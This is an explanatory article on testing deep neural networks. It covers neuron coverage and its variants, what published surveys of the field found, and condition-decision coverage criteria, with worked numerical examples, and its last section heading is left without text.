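# Testing deep neural networks: what the surveys cover and whether test criteria predict real failures

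## What does it mean to test a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers an algorithm fitted to examples, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Testing one means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs to find where it goes wrong. The vocabulary comes from software engineering, where testing is decades old, and since 2017 software engineers have tried to apply their methods to neural networks too. Some of these methods work poorly on networks because of how networks compute.

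### A small image classifier

The usual small example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. MNIST, a public dataset, holds 70,000 grey images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every image has a label, the correct digit, which a person usually supplies. LeNet-5, an early design for this task, takes the 784 pixel values and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested a version with 268 neurons.

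A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has the weights 1.5 and −1, the inputs 0.9 and 0.2 give a sum of 1.15, which is also the activation. The inputs 0.2 and 0.9 give a sum of −0.6, so the activation is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the ten scores.

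A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and another 10,000 held out as a test set. Because the test set is not used in training, accuracy on it reflects how the network handles new digits rather than how well it reproduces old ones. Developers often keep a third set, the validation data, for choosing settings such as the number of layers. In its *CTAI Syllabus v2.0* of April 2026, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, calls for a final test on data independent of the training and validation data. The LeNet-5 of Pei and colleagues classified 98.96% of the test images correctly and got 104 wrong.

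### Mispredictions, faults and failures

Each of those 104 answers is a misprediction, an output that differs from the correct answer, such as a 9 for an image of a 4. In ordinary software, a wrong output is close to proof of a bug. But a classifier is statistical and cannot guarantee perfect accuracy, so *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) warns against inferring a bug from a single wrong classification.

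A fault is a defect in the code, data, settings or training that produced the network. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) collects real faults from code repositories, a programmers' question site and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels (for a colour image, the red, green and blue values) in the first position instead of the last, and the program ran without an error message. Other developers had not scaled their inputs, or had trained on wrong labels. A network can therefore be faulty even when its code has no bugs. Of the 21 developers who answered a follow-up survey, 95% had encountered problems with training data.

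ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines a failure as a system or component not doing what it is required to do within the limits set for it. In this subject, it is convenient to keep the word for failures of the whole system in use. Pei and colleagues give the example of a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a white trailer, which the system had not recognised as an obstacle against a bright sky.

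Mispredictions, faults and failures do not imply one another. If a car's network misreads a sign in one video frame and reads it correctly in the next thirty, there may be no failure, and a car can leave its lane because of a worn actuator while every output of its network is correct. One fault can also cause many mispredictions. If the training data contain no sevens written with a crossbar, that fault could produce a hundred mispredictions on crossed sevens, and a test suite full of them would look very effective while exposing a single fault. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) objects to ranking test suites by misprediction rate for this reason, because testers want to find many distinct faults and repeated evidence of the same one wastes labelling effort.

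The same paper, however, takes any misprediction to imply a fault in the network, which contradicts the warning above. The disagreement is partly about what "fault" means. Almost any wrong answer can be blamed on some gap in the training data. But according to *TopoMap* (2025), Humbatova and colleagues define a fault more narrowly, as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake in development or training. Under that definition, a network without a fault can still mispredict a handwritten digit that might be a 4 or a 9. The narrower definition is more useful to developers, who need something to repair, but it is harder to apply in experiments because the causes of mispredictions are harder to count than the mispredictions themselves. The research literature also uses "failure" for what is called a misprediction here.

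### Test suites, oracles and coverage

*Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, describes software testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, suitably selected from a domain that is usually infinite. The digit classifier's domain is finite but far too large to test in full. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10 to the power 1,888 possible images, nearly all of them noise. The inputs a tester selects make up the test suite.

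Running the test suite is useful only if a person or program can judge whether the outputs are correct. Testers call any means of judging this an oracle. A sorting program has a simple one, since a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) points out that where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to determine whether the behaviour is right. For a digit image, the oracle is normally the label, so a person must already have identified the digit. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem as especially severe for learned systems, because people build them to answer questions that have no answer yet.

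A coverage criterion helps testers select cases by listing what a test suite should exercise and measuring how much of that list it did exercise. Statement coverage measures the share of a program's lines that ran at least once, and branch coverage does the same for the outcomes of each decision in the code. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random tests will almost never hit that value, but a statement coverage report marks the buggy line as one that never ran, so the tester knows where to look.

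### Why code coverage reveals little about a network

A network has no such line, as Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz*. In its basic form, a network's code is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element of the result. The code may contain many branches, but most depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly at all on the values inside them. For example, both pairs of inputs to the neuron with weights 1.5 and −1 go through the same multiplication, addition and cut-off at zero, but one gives 1.15 and the other gives 0. The network uses its weights to distinguish a 4 from a 9, and running a line of code once exercises very little of what those weights can do.

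In 2017, Pei and colleagues measured two kinds of coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, using ten random inputs from each test set. Code coverage was the share of lines run in the Python code for training and testing the network. Neuron coverage was the share of neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold for at least one input. They set the threshold at 0.75 and, where necessary, rescaled activations to run from 0 to 1 within a layer.

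| Dataset | Line coverage, all three networks | Neuron coverage, network by network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving (road images) | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| VirusTotal (PDF files) | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Drebin (Android apps) | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

Ten inputs were enough to run all the code in every network, but they never raised neuron coverage above 34%. For most of the networks, a single random input ran all the code. With the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, neuron coverage rose to 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in the three digit classifiers.

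The comparison shows that code coverage cannot separate a thorough test suite from a careless one, because it reaches its maximum after one input. The evidence that neuron coverage measures thoroughness better is weaker, because the low neuron coverage figures depend heavily on the threshold. Odena and Goodfellow, who describe the criterion with a threshold of zero, cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST images bring a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage. At that threshold, neuron coverage reaches its maximum almost as fast as code coverage. Pei and colleagues did offer some evidence that activations follow the content of an image. In their LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. But neuron coverage could vary with the inputs and still be unrelated to errors, and the comparison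 with code coverage could not settle whether it is. Neuron coverage has nonetheless spread beyond research, and the 2026 syllabus for AI testers lists it and two of its variants among its keywords.

### Why accuracy on a held-out set is not enough

Most developers judge a network by its accuracy on held-out data, which is a useful measure. The ISTQB syllabus gives 95% accuracy as an example of an acceptance criterion for an image recognition system. A system that misclassifies 500 of 10,000 test images meets this criterion, no matter which images it gets wrong.

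Random test sets can easily miss rare cases. If a certain kind of image turns up once in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has about one chance in ten of containing one. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and goes wrong when the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both strongly active. Ordinary testing would reveal the fault only if the test set included a picture such as one of a clown. Odena and Goodfellow produced a real example by training a digit classifier with a deliberately poor implementation of its error calculation. It reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no image in MNIST triggered a numerical error, but random changes to the images quickly produced inputs for which the calculation returned "not a number" instead of a value.

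A held-out set also normally comes from the same collection as the training data, often by a random split, so it shares the training data's peculiarities. If everyone who contributed to the collection wrote sevens without a crossbar, the test set has no crossed sevens either. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually don't fully represent future data, and they recommend further testing after deployment. Conditions also change once a system is in service, and even a small change can cause an error. One of the driving networks that Pei and colleagues tested correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy of it.

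A larger and more varied test set would help with both problems. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, but each one added to the test set needs a label, and labelling costs money. Digits are easy to label, but even a security professional may have to run a possibly malicious program file in isolation to find out what it does. Pei and colleagues conclude that this kind of labelling scales poorly.

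Research on adversarial examples drew attention to the limits of held-out accuracy. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the change as very small, often invisible, and effective on well-trained networks. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the scores and adjust all the pixels together to push the network towards a wrong answer. Because the change is so small, an altered image of a 4 still looks like a 4, so testers can keep its original label without having anyone judge it again. An adversarial example proves that the network mispredicts that input, but it doesn't show how often similar errors occur on natural inputs, which come from the world without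 such tampering.

### The testing loop

The methods software engineers have developed since 2017 fall into three main groups. Coverage methods measure which parts of a network's behaviour a test suite has exercised. Generation methods produce inputs that make the network fail, mostly using techniques from adversarial research. Oracle methods aim to recognise wrong outputs without asking a person each time.

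*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes in general form how these parts fit together in a loop. For the digit classifier, the tester might start with a pool of ordinary images, called seeds. A program picks one and alters it, perhaps by shifting it two pixels or adding faint noise. The network processes the altered image while the program records the activations. If these count as new under the coverage criterion, the image joins the pool and can be altered again. An oracle also checks the output. A two-pixel shift doesn't change which digit the image shows, so a changed answer indicates that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the program saves the image for the developers. The loop stops when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

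By then the pool may be large and mostly unlabeled, so a further step selects or ranks inputs for a person to examine. Developers can then look for the faults that caused the mispredictions, or add the new images to the training data and retrain the network.

Coverage determines which altered images the loop keeps, and it can also determine when the loop stops. Both uses assume that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding erroneous behaviour, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. If it were false, the loop would still produce altered images and the oracle would still catch some errors among them, but a high coverage score would be no reason to trust the network.

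## What do the surveys of the field cover?

The surveys of neural network testing mainly collect, sort and count papers, so they cannot settle whether higher coverage goes with more errors found. Even a hundred papers proposing coverage criteria would show only that researchers are interested in coverage, since the criteria could still be worthless. The surveys do show which problems researchers worked on, which they neglected, and how strong the surveyors thought the evidence was. The counts need some care because they depend heavily on how each group searched for papers.

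### The main surveys

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) reviews methods for finding faults in programs that learn from data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) covers a wider subject. It defines trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, meaning that a manufacturer must show an authority that a product behaves correctly before it goes into use, and someone must be able to explain any unexpected behaviour afterwards. Testing is one of the methods the survey considers for certification.

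Three groups then collected papers on machine learning testing within months of one another. Zhang and colleagues set out to cover the whole subject, including tests for fairness and privacy. The other two groups carried out systematic mappings, which means they wrote down their questions and selection rules, then classified the papers they found and counted the papers in each class. The mappings are *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) and *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020). Riccio and colleagues asked 33 questions, 16 of them about how researchers had evaluated their methods.

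More recent surveys cover narrower topics in more detail. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways of testing a network while labelling few or no inputs. A 2025 survey by a separate group, Guo and colleagues, is limited to coverage-guided testing. It also lists a 2025 survey on testing deep learning libraries, the shared software developers use to build and train networks.

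| Survey | Subject | Papers | Collected up to | Main way of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Faults in machine learning programs | 39, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 2018 | Data or model; concept or implementation |
| Huang and colleagues | Safety and trustworthiness of networks | 202 | 2018 (revised 2020) | Verification, testing, attack and defence, interpretability |
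| Sherin and colleagues | Testing of machine learning programs | 37 | January 2019 | Type of contribution, research and testing approach |
| Riccio and colleagues | Whether systems with learned components do their job | 70 | February 2019 | Problem, approach, evaluation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Machine learning testing in general | 144 | June 2019 | Workflow, property, component, application |
| Hu and colleagues | Testing with little labelling | 90 | July 2023 | Task, then research community |
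| Guo and colleagues | Coverage-guided testing | 89 | April 2025 | Access to the network's internals; granularity |

The surveys barely cover large language models, the networks that most people now use directly. Hu and colleagues mention them as a subject for future work. Guo and colleagues note that coverage-guided testing rarely targets generative models, which produce new data such as text instead of choosing a label.

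### Why the paper counts differ

Sherin and colleagues stopped collecting in January 2019 with 37 papers, Riccio and colleagues searched in February and ended with 70, and Zhang and colleagues had 144 by June. Although the field was growing fast, most of the difference between the three surveys must come from their scope and rules, since Zhang and colleagues' total rose only from 118 at the end of 2018 to 144 in June 2019.

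Zhang and colleagues found 50 papers through 81 keyword searches and another 59 by following up related work. They then emailed the papers' authors to ask what was missing, which led to 35 more. This step probably caught work that keyword searches would have missed, but it favours researchers who replied and people they know. Zhang and colleagues included any paper that met at least one of four conditions, one of which was discussing the general idea of machine learning testing. Riccio and colleagues included only papers that proposed a technique for checking that a system does its job, which excluded work on security.

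The mapping by Riccio and colleagues also shows how filtering by venue can affect a survey's coverage. Their query of Scopus, a large database of abstracts, returned 25,082 computer science papers in English. They kept the 1,035 whose journal or conference had "software" in its name. Most of the papers they dropped were surely irrelevant, since many papers mention neural networks and testing in some other connection. Adding preprints (papers posted online before peer review) brought the total to 1,175 candidates, which closer reading reduced to 47. They then followed citations to and from the 47 and found 23 more relevant papers, none of which had turned up in the database search. These 23 made up a third of the final collection. Riccio and colleagues attribute this to the fragmentation of the research, some of which appears at machine learning venues.

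Sherin and colleagues argue that surveys without an explicit protocol suffer from selection bias and cannot be repeated. A protocol lets readers check how the authors chose their papers, but it cannot make up for narrow selection rules. Sherin and colleagues started with 1,654 papers and ended with the smallest collection of the seven surveys.

Inconsistent vocabulary also makes relevant papers harder to find. Hu and colleagues searched only titles, because searching abstracts would have returned more than 10,000 papers, most of them irrelevant. The title search found 35 relevant papers, and citations led to another 55. In 46 papers on picking out the inputs that a network gets wrong, Hu and colleagues counted 14 names for this task, including "test selection", "error detection" and "failure prediction". This variety may help explain why citations led to more papers than the title search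 did.

### What each classification shows

Ben Braiek and Khomh sort faults by where they arise. In the data, some features may contribute nothing, or the code that prepares the data may have become too tangled for anyone to fully understand. In the model, the training examples may not represent the real problem, or a programmer may have misread the formulas of the learning algorithm. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model give *n* × *m* combinations to consider, before counting faults in the code. Their classification suits a developer who has a wrong output and needs to know where to look. It is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether a test suite is thorough, because it describes the origins of faults and has no obvious place for test quality.

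Huang and colleagues compare testing with verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property, such as giving the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A proof covers all those images, including ones nobody would have thought to test. But the computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and at the time of the survey verification methods either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing works on much larger networks but doesn't provide a guarantee. This comparison is the main benefit of Huang and colleagues' scheme, and it is missing from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which leaves out verification.

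The surveys put similar methods in different chapters. Huang and colleagues discuss rotated and shifted images under adversarial attacks, while Zhang and colleagues discuss rotated and shifted road images under the generation of test inputs. Someone who read only the testing chapter of Huang and colleagues could therefore miss work that is classified as testing in other surveys.

Zhang and colleagues classify the same 144 papers in four ways: by the stage of testing, by the property tested (such as correctness or fairness), by the component where a bug may lie, and by application. A paper can appear under several headings. This classification makes gaps easy to spot. Around 120 of the papers test supervised learning, in which the training examples have labels, and only one tests reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Correctness and robustness account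 for 93 papers, while privacy, efficiency and interpretability have only a few. But the classification also splits the description of a single method across sections. *DeepXplore*, for instance, appears under input generation, while the neuron coverage that guides it is discussed later, under adequacy, so a reader needs both sections to judge the method.

Riccio and colleagues examined, among other things, what each technique tests. In 64% of the papers they reviewed, it was a learned model on its own, and in 27% it was a complete system, such as a car in a simulator. Only one paper tested how several learned models interact. Tests of a model alone cannot show which of its mispredictions would make the whole system fail. A survey organized only by technique would not show how much of the research tests only the model.

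Hu and colleagues mainly divide the 90 papers they survey by research community, with 43 from software engineering and 32 from machine learning. The software engineers mostly looked for mispredictions, and nearly all of their methods require people to label a sample of inputs. The machine learning researchers more often estimated a network's accuracy, and 20 of their 32 papers did this, or pursued a related goal, without any new labels. The two communities had been working on related problems under different names. Hu and colleagues consider coverage only as a way to choose inputs.

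Guo and colleagues classify coverage criteria by how much access to the network they require. Black-box criteria use only inputs and outputs. Grey-box criteria also use some internal information, such as activations, and white-box criteria need full access, including the weights. Grey-box criteria make up 73.4% of the total, white-box 13.9% and black-box 12.7%, so few criteria are available to a tester who can reach a network only over the internet.

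The surveys define these labels differently. Riccio and colleagues call any method that reads activations white-box, which includes neuron coverage, but neuron coverage is grey-box under the definition of Guo and colleagues. Riccio and colleagues found that 43% of techniques needed white-box access. The lower 2025 figure of 13.9% does not establish a decline, because the definitions differ and it counts coverage criteria rather than testing techniques.

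Guo and colleagues also sort the white-box and grey-box criteria for ordinary feedforward networks by granularity, the size of the part a criterion examines. Criteria that follow activations through several layers are the most common, at 35.4%. Criteria for single neurons make up 33.3%, those for patterns within a layer 27.1%, and those for the connections between neurons 4.2%. These shares show where work on new criteria has concentrated, but the categories group some criteria with very different purposes. Surprise coverage, which measures how far activations lie from those seen in training, counts as multi-layer because it can compare activations across layers, but its purpose has little in common with listing the paths through a network. Guo and colleagues partly make up for this by recording separately which criteria use the training data.

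### Where coverage, adversarial and oracle work appear

| Survey | Coverage | Adversarial work | Oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A large part of the testing chapter | A chapter of its own, with defences | No separate heading under testing |
| Zhang and colleagues | A stage of testing, under "adequacy" | Under input generation and under robustness | A stage of testing |
| Riccio and colleagues | One of 11 problems, with 12 papers | One way to generate inputs, with 5 papers | One of 11 problems, with 13 papers |
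| Hu and colleagues | One means of choosing inputs | Detection of adversarial inputs excluded | People label the chosen inputs |
| Guo and colleagues | The whole subject | A separate field with a different aim | A step in the testing loop |

Ben Braiek and Khomh's survey does not fit this table well. They say faults in learning code are hard to detect partly because there is no oracle, meaning that nobody knows in advance which weights a correct program should arrive at.

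The surveys are least consistent in how they treat adversarial work. Riccio and colleagues leave security to other reviewers because many adversarial inputs would hardly ever occur without an attack, but they include five papers that use such inputs for ordinary testing. Guo and colleagues separate the two fields by purpose. They say attacks are meant to find wrong answers, while coverage-guided testing is meant to exercise parts of the network that tests rarely reach. But many of the generators in their survey, beginning with *DeepXplore*, search for both high coverage and wrong answers, and one builds a known attack into its search. Separating the fields is a reasonable way to limit a survey's length, but coverage-guided testing doesn't avoid the difficulties of adversarial inputs.

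Riccio and colleagues classified 70 papers by the problem each addressed and by what each produced. Oracles were the most common problem, with 13 papers. But of the 55 papers counted by what they produced, 33 produced test inputs and only 12 produced oracles, and Riccio and colleagues concluded that oracles had received much less attention than input generation. The second count is probably the better guide to what a tester could use.

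### How Guo and colleagues chose their papers

Guo and colleagues report each step of how they selected papers for the 2025 survey, which makes it a good case for seeing how selection rules affect findings. They first searched four conferences and three journals, all leading software engineering venues, by hand for work that appeared between October 2017 and April 2025, and found 44 papers. They drew their search terms from these papers, combining words for neural networks with words such as "neuron coverage", "test selection" and "fuzz" (fuzzing is testing with large numbers of automatically altered inputs). The combined search returned 2,920 hits from seven databases, many of them duplicates. Screening left 82 papers, and following citations added seven, for a total of 89.

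The survey excluded earlier surveys, books, technical reports and work on ordinary software. It also excluded papers with no clear method for validating the proposed technique, so it probably makes the field look more careful than it is. That exclusion would also inflate any estimate, based on this collection, of how many papers in the field include an evaluation.

Preprints and short papers needed at least ten citations to be included. Only two preprints qualified, about 2% of the collection, whereas 22.9% of the papers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues were unpublished. Part of that gap exists because early preprints often become conference papers later. Of the 30 preprints that Riccio and colleagues included in 2019, 18 had passed peer review by the time they published their survey. But the citation rule also disproportionately excludes the newest work, since a preprint from January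 2025 had only a few months to collect ten citations. It also selects for attention rather than quality, because researchers cite even a weak test criterion when they use it as a baseline.

Software engineering venues published more than two-thirds of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues collected. They take this as a sign of the subject's prominence among software engineers, which may well be true, but they also started their search at software engineering venues. The seven venues where they started account for 44 of the 89 papers, according to their own table, and they took the search terms for the rest from those 44. Their search could easily have missed machine learning research on unusual activations that didn't use the vocabulary of testing. Zhang and colleagues, who started from general databases and covered a broader subject, found 38.2% of their papers at software engineering venues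 and 19.4% at artificial intelligence venues.

### Growth, and the dip of 2021

The field was very small before 2017. Zhang and colleagues found 21 papers from 2007 through 2016, 26 from 2017 and 71 from 2018. In the narrower area of testing with few labels, Hu and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers led at first and software engineers have recently become more active.

Research on coverage-guided testing has also grown since 2017, but Guo and colleagues report a slight fall in publications in 2021. They write that growing scepticism about whether coverage criteria were reliable led to critical studies and this slowdown. They also report that new methods responding to these doubts revived the field from 2022.

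The timing is consistent with scepticism having caused the dip. "Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?", by Harel-Canada and colleagues, appeared in 2020, and its readers would have needed some months to change their plans. But the collection averages only about 12 papers a year, so a slight fall may amount to a handful of papers, which a few slow reviews could also explain. The pandemic disrupted research in the same period. Even if scepticism did cause the dip, the recovery would show only that researchers had returned to the subject. Experiments are needed to determine whether the newer criteria deserve more trust.

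### How settled the authors thought the field was

Surveys from 2019 and 2020 described a field with many proposals and little agreement on how to judge them. Sherin and colleagues concluded that there was not enough empirical evidence to compare the techniques. Zhang and colleagues compared the testing of ordinary software and machine learning in a table. Under adequacy criteria, the table lists coverage and mutation score (the share of planted faults that the tests detect) for ordinary software, and "unknown" for machine learning.

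Huang and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that high coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected bugs, though they presented this as an intuition.

Riccio and colleagues gave the most detailed criticism. In their view, machine learning testing lacked a clear, shared research methodology. Researchers had proposed measures of test quality without theoretical foundation or empirical validation, and had shown only that the measures react to adversarial examples. Whether the measures make testing more thorough in practice was "still to be demonstrated". Researchers often chose thresholds, such as the one for neuron coverage, without explaining the choice or checking how much it affected the results. Researchers also had no collection of real faults for experiments, so they substituted errors on adversarial inputs, which Riccio and colleagues found "quite unconvincing". Their judgment deserves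 more weight than the general calls for further research that end most surveys, because they examined each paper's evaluation as well as its method.

The criticisms made in 2020 no longer fully describe the field, but more recent surveys report related problems. Hu and colleagues still found inconsistent definitions of the same task, and a widely used measure of success that becomes misleading when a test set contains more mispredictions than the tester can label. Guo and colleagues call for standardised evaluation. They also list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge, eight years after researchers began using coverage to guide neural network testing.

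## How is coverage measured inside a network?

Most coverage criteria for neural networks count how many targets inside the network, such as neurons, a test suite reaches. They define targets differently, and small differences in the definition can change the score a lot. Below, *T* is the test suite, *N* is the number of neurons in the network, and *a*(*x*, *n*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*.

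### Neuron coverage and its variants

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage by analogy with statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. For a threshold *t*,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons *n* with *a*(*x*, *n*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / *N*

The reasoning behind the threshold is that a neuron has less influence on the next layer as its activation gets lower, and none when the activation is zero. But the analogy with program statements is loose, because a statement either runs or doesn't, while a neuron with an activation of 0.4 still affects the network's answer even though it falls below a threshold of 0.5.

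*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) objects to using the same threshold for every neuron, because neurons differ in the average and spread of their activations. If a neuron's activations are always near 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 will leave it uncovered however good the tests are. The paper also objects to how Pei and colleagues rescale activations separately for each input, because the same rescaled value can then represent different original activations.

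Most of the criteria that Ma and colleagues propose give each neuron its own range, from the lowest to the highest activation it reaches on the training data. Activations inside this range represent the neuron's main behaviour, and those outside it represent corner cases. Ma and colleagues expect defects in both.

For the main behaviour, they divide each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

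*k*-multisection coverage = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × *N*)

For the corner cases, let *U* be the number of neurons that go above their range for at least one test input, and *L* the number that go below it:

boundary coverage = (*U* + *L*) / (2 × *N*)

strong-activation coverage = *U* / *N*

The remaining two criteria compare neurons within a layer and don't need the training data:

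top-*k* coverage = (number of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one *x* in *T*) / *N*

For each input, the top-*k* pattern is the list of the *k* most active neurons in every layer. The score is the number of different patterns that the test suite produces.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each with activations from 0 to 1 on the training data. Three test inputs give these activations:

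| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Input C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

The scores are:

| Criterion | Targets reached | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 3/4 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Neurons 1 and 3 | 2/4 |
| Two-section coverage | Both halves of the range for neurons 1, 2 and 3, and the lower half for neuron 4 | 7/8 |
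| Strong-activation coverage | Neuron 3, at 1.3 | 1/4 |
| Boundary coverage | The upper side of neuron 3 | 1/8 |
| Top-1 coverage | Neurons 1 and 3 | 2/4 |

The same three inputs score anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%, so percentages from different criteria are not comparable.

The example also shows why Ma and colleagues objected to rescaling. Neuron 3 has an activation of 0.6 on input A, and neuron 2 has the same activation on input C. If each input's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the layer, neuron 3's value becomes 0.67 but neuron 2's becomes 0.46, because input C has a much larger maximum. At a threshold of 0.5, neuron 2 no longer counts as covered, so neuron coverage drops from 3/4 to 2/4. Rescaling also sets the layer's most active neuron to 1 for every input, so almost any input covers at least one neuron per layer, however weak its activations are.

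A different problem with boundary coverage is that some targets may be unreachable. If the neurons in the example use ReLU, they can't have negative activations. Their lower limits are all zero, so no input could reach the four lower targets, and boundary coverage can't exceed 4/8. The lower target is unreachable for any ReLU neuron that receives a negative sum from at least one training input. Ma and colleagues found that strong-activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage (14.9% against 8.6% for the MNIST test set on LeNet-5, for instance) and suggested ReLU as the likely reason. A tester can't tell from a boundary coverage of 8.6% how many of the remaining targets better tests could reach.

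The size of the test suite limits *k*-multisection coverage, since each input can cover at most one section per neuron. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through ResNet-50, a large image classifier, using 10,000 sections per neuron. Coverage was 22.8%, but the maximum possible with 5,000 images was 50%. The same photographs produced 4,999 different top-*k* patterns, even with *k* = 1, so the pattern score was little more than a count of the images.

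Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets to find out whether their criteria respond to errors. On LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, 10,000 adversarial images from one attack raised strong-activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and top-1 coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%. Neuron coverage stayed almost the same at all four thresholds they tried. They took the increases as a sign that higher coverage on their criteria may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the added images doubled the size of the test suite, and adding tests can never lower any of these scores. Adding 10,000 ordinary images instead might have produced some of the same increase, but they did not report that comparison.

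Even the criteria without a threshold depend on how the tester sets them up. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs neuron coverage and several of these variants from one command line. Users can choose what fraction of the training data the tool uses to find each neuron's range. A smaller fraction can narrow these ranges but not widen them, so a test suite's boundary coverage can only rise or stay the same.

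### Condition-decision criteria

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a stricter criterion for ordinary software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). NASA developed it, and avionics guidance uses it for the most critical programs. Suppose a program acts only if (*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4. The whole expression is the decision, and its three parts are conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Two tests can show this for *a* > 3 if *b* is not 0 and *c* is not 4 in either test, and *a* is greater than 3 in only one. Four tests are enough for all three conditions.

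In a network, Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if the sum it receives is zero or more, and negative if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Each target is a pair of neurons, one condition and one decision, and covering it takes two test inputs. The four criteria differ in what must change between the two inputs:

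| Criterion | Condition neuron and the rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | The condition neuron changes sign and all others keep theirs | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | No neuron changes sign, but the condition neuron's value changes significantly | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | The condition neuron changes sign and all others keep theirs | Keeps its sign, but its value changes significantly |
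| Value-value | No neuron changes sign, but the condition neuron's value changes significantly | Keeps its sign, but its value changes significantly |

For each criterion,

coverage = (number of pairs that some two inputs in *T* cover) / (number of all pairs)

The tester decides what counts as a significant change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They describe these thresholds as experimental. The definitions also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.

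Sun and colleagues say sign-sign coverage provides evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron, but their own example shows that this isn't always so. In the example, three neurons feed a fourth with weights of 2, −7 and 1. One input gives the three neurons activations of 0.4, 0 and 0, so the fourth neuron receives a sum of 0.8. Another input gives them activations of 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is −14. Of the three, only the first changes sign (the second received a sum of exactly zero on the first input, which counts as positive). The fourth also changes sign, so the first and fourth neurons count as a covered pair. But the sum falls mainly because the second neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2. If the first neuron had stayed at 0.4, the sum would have been −13.2 and the fourth neuron would still have changed sign. Sign-sign coverage holds the other neurons'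 signs fixed but not their values, so it is weaker than MC/DC at showing an independent effect.

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. If a decision neuron changes sign between two inputs, its sign must be positive for one of them, so a test suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage at a threshold of about zero. It also has many more targets to cover, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs.

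### Paths and combinations

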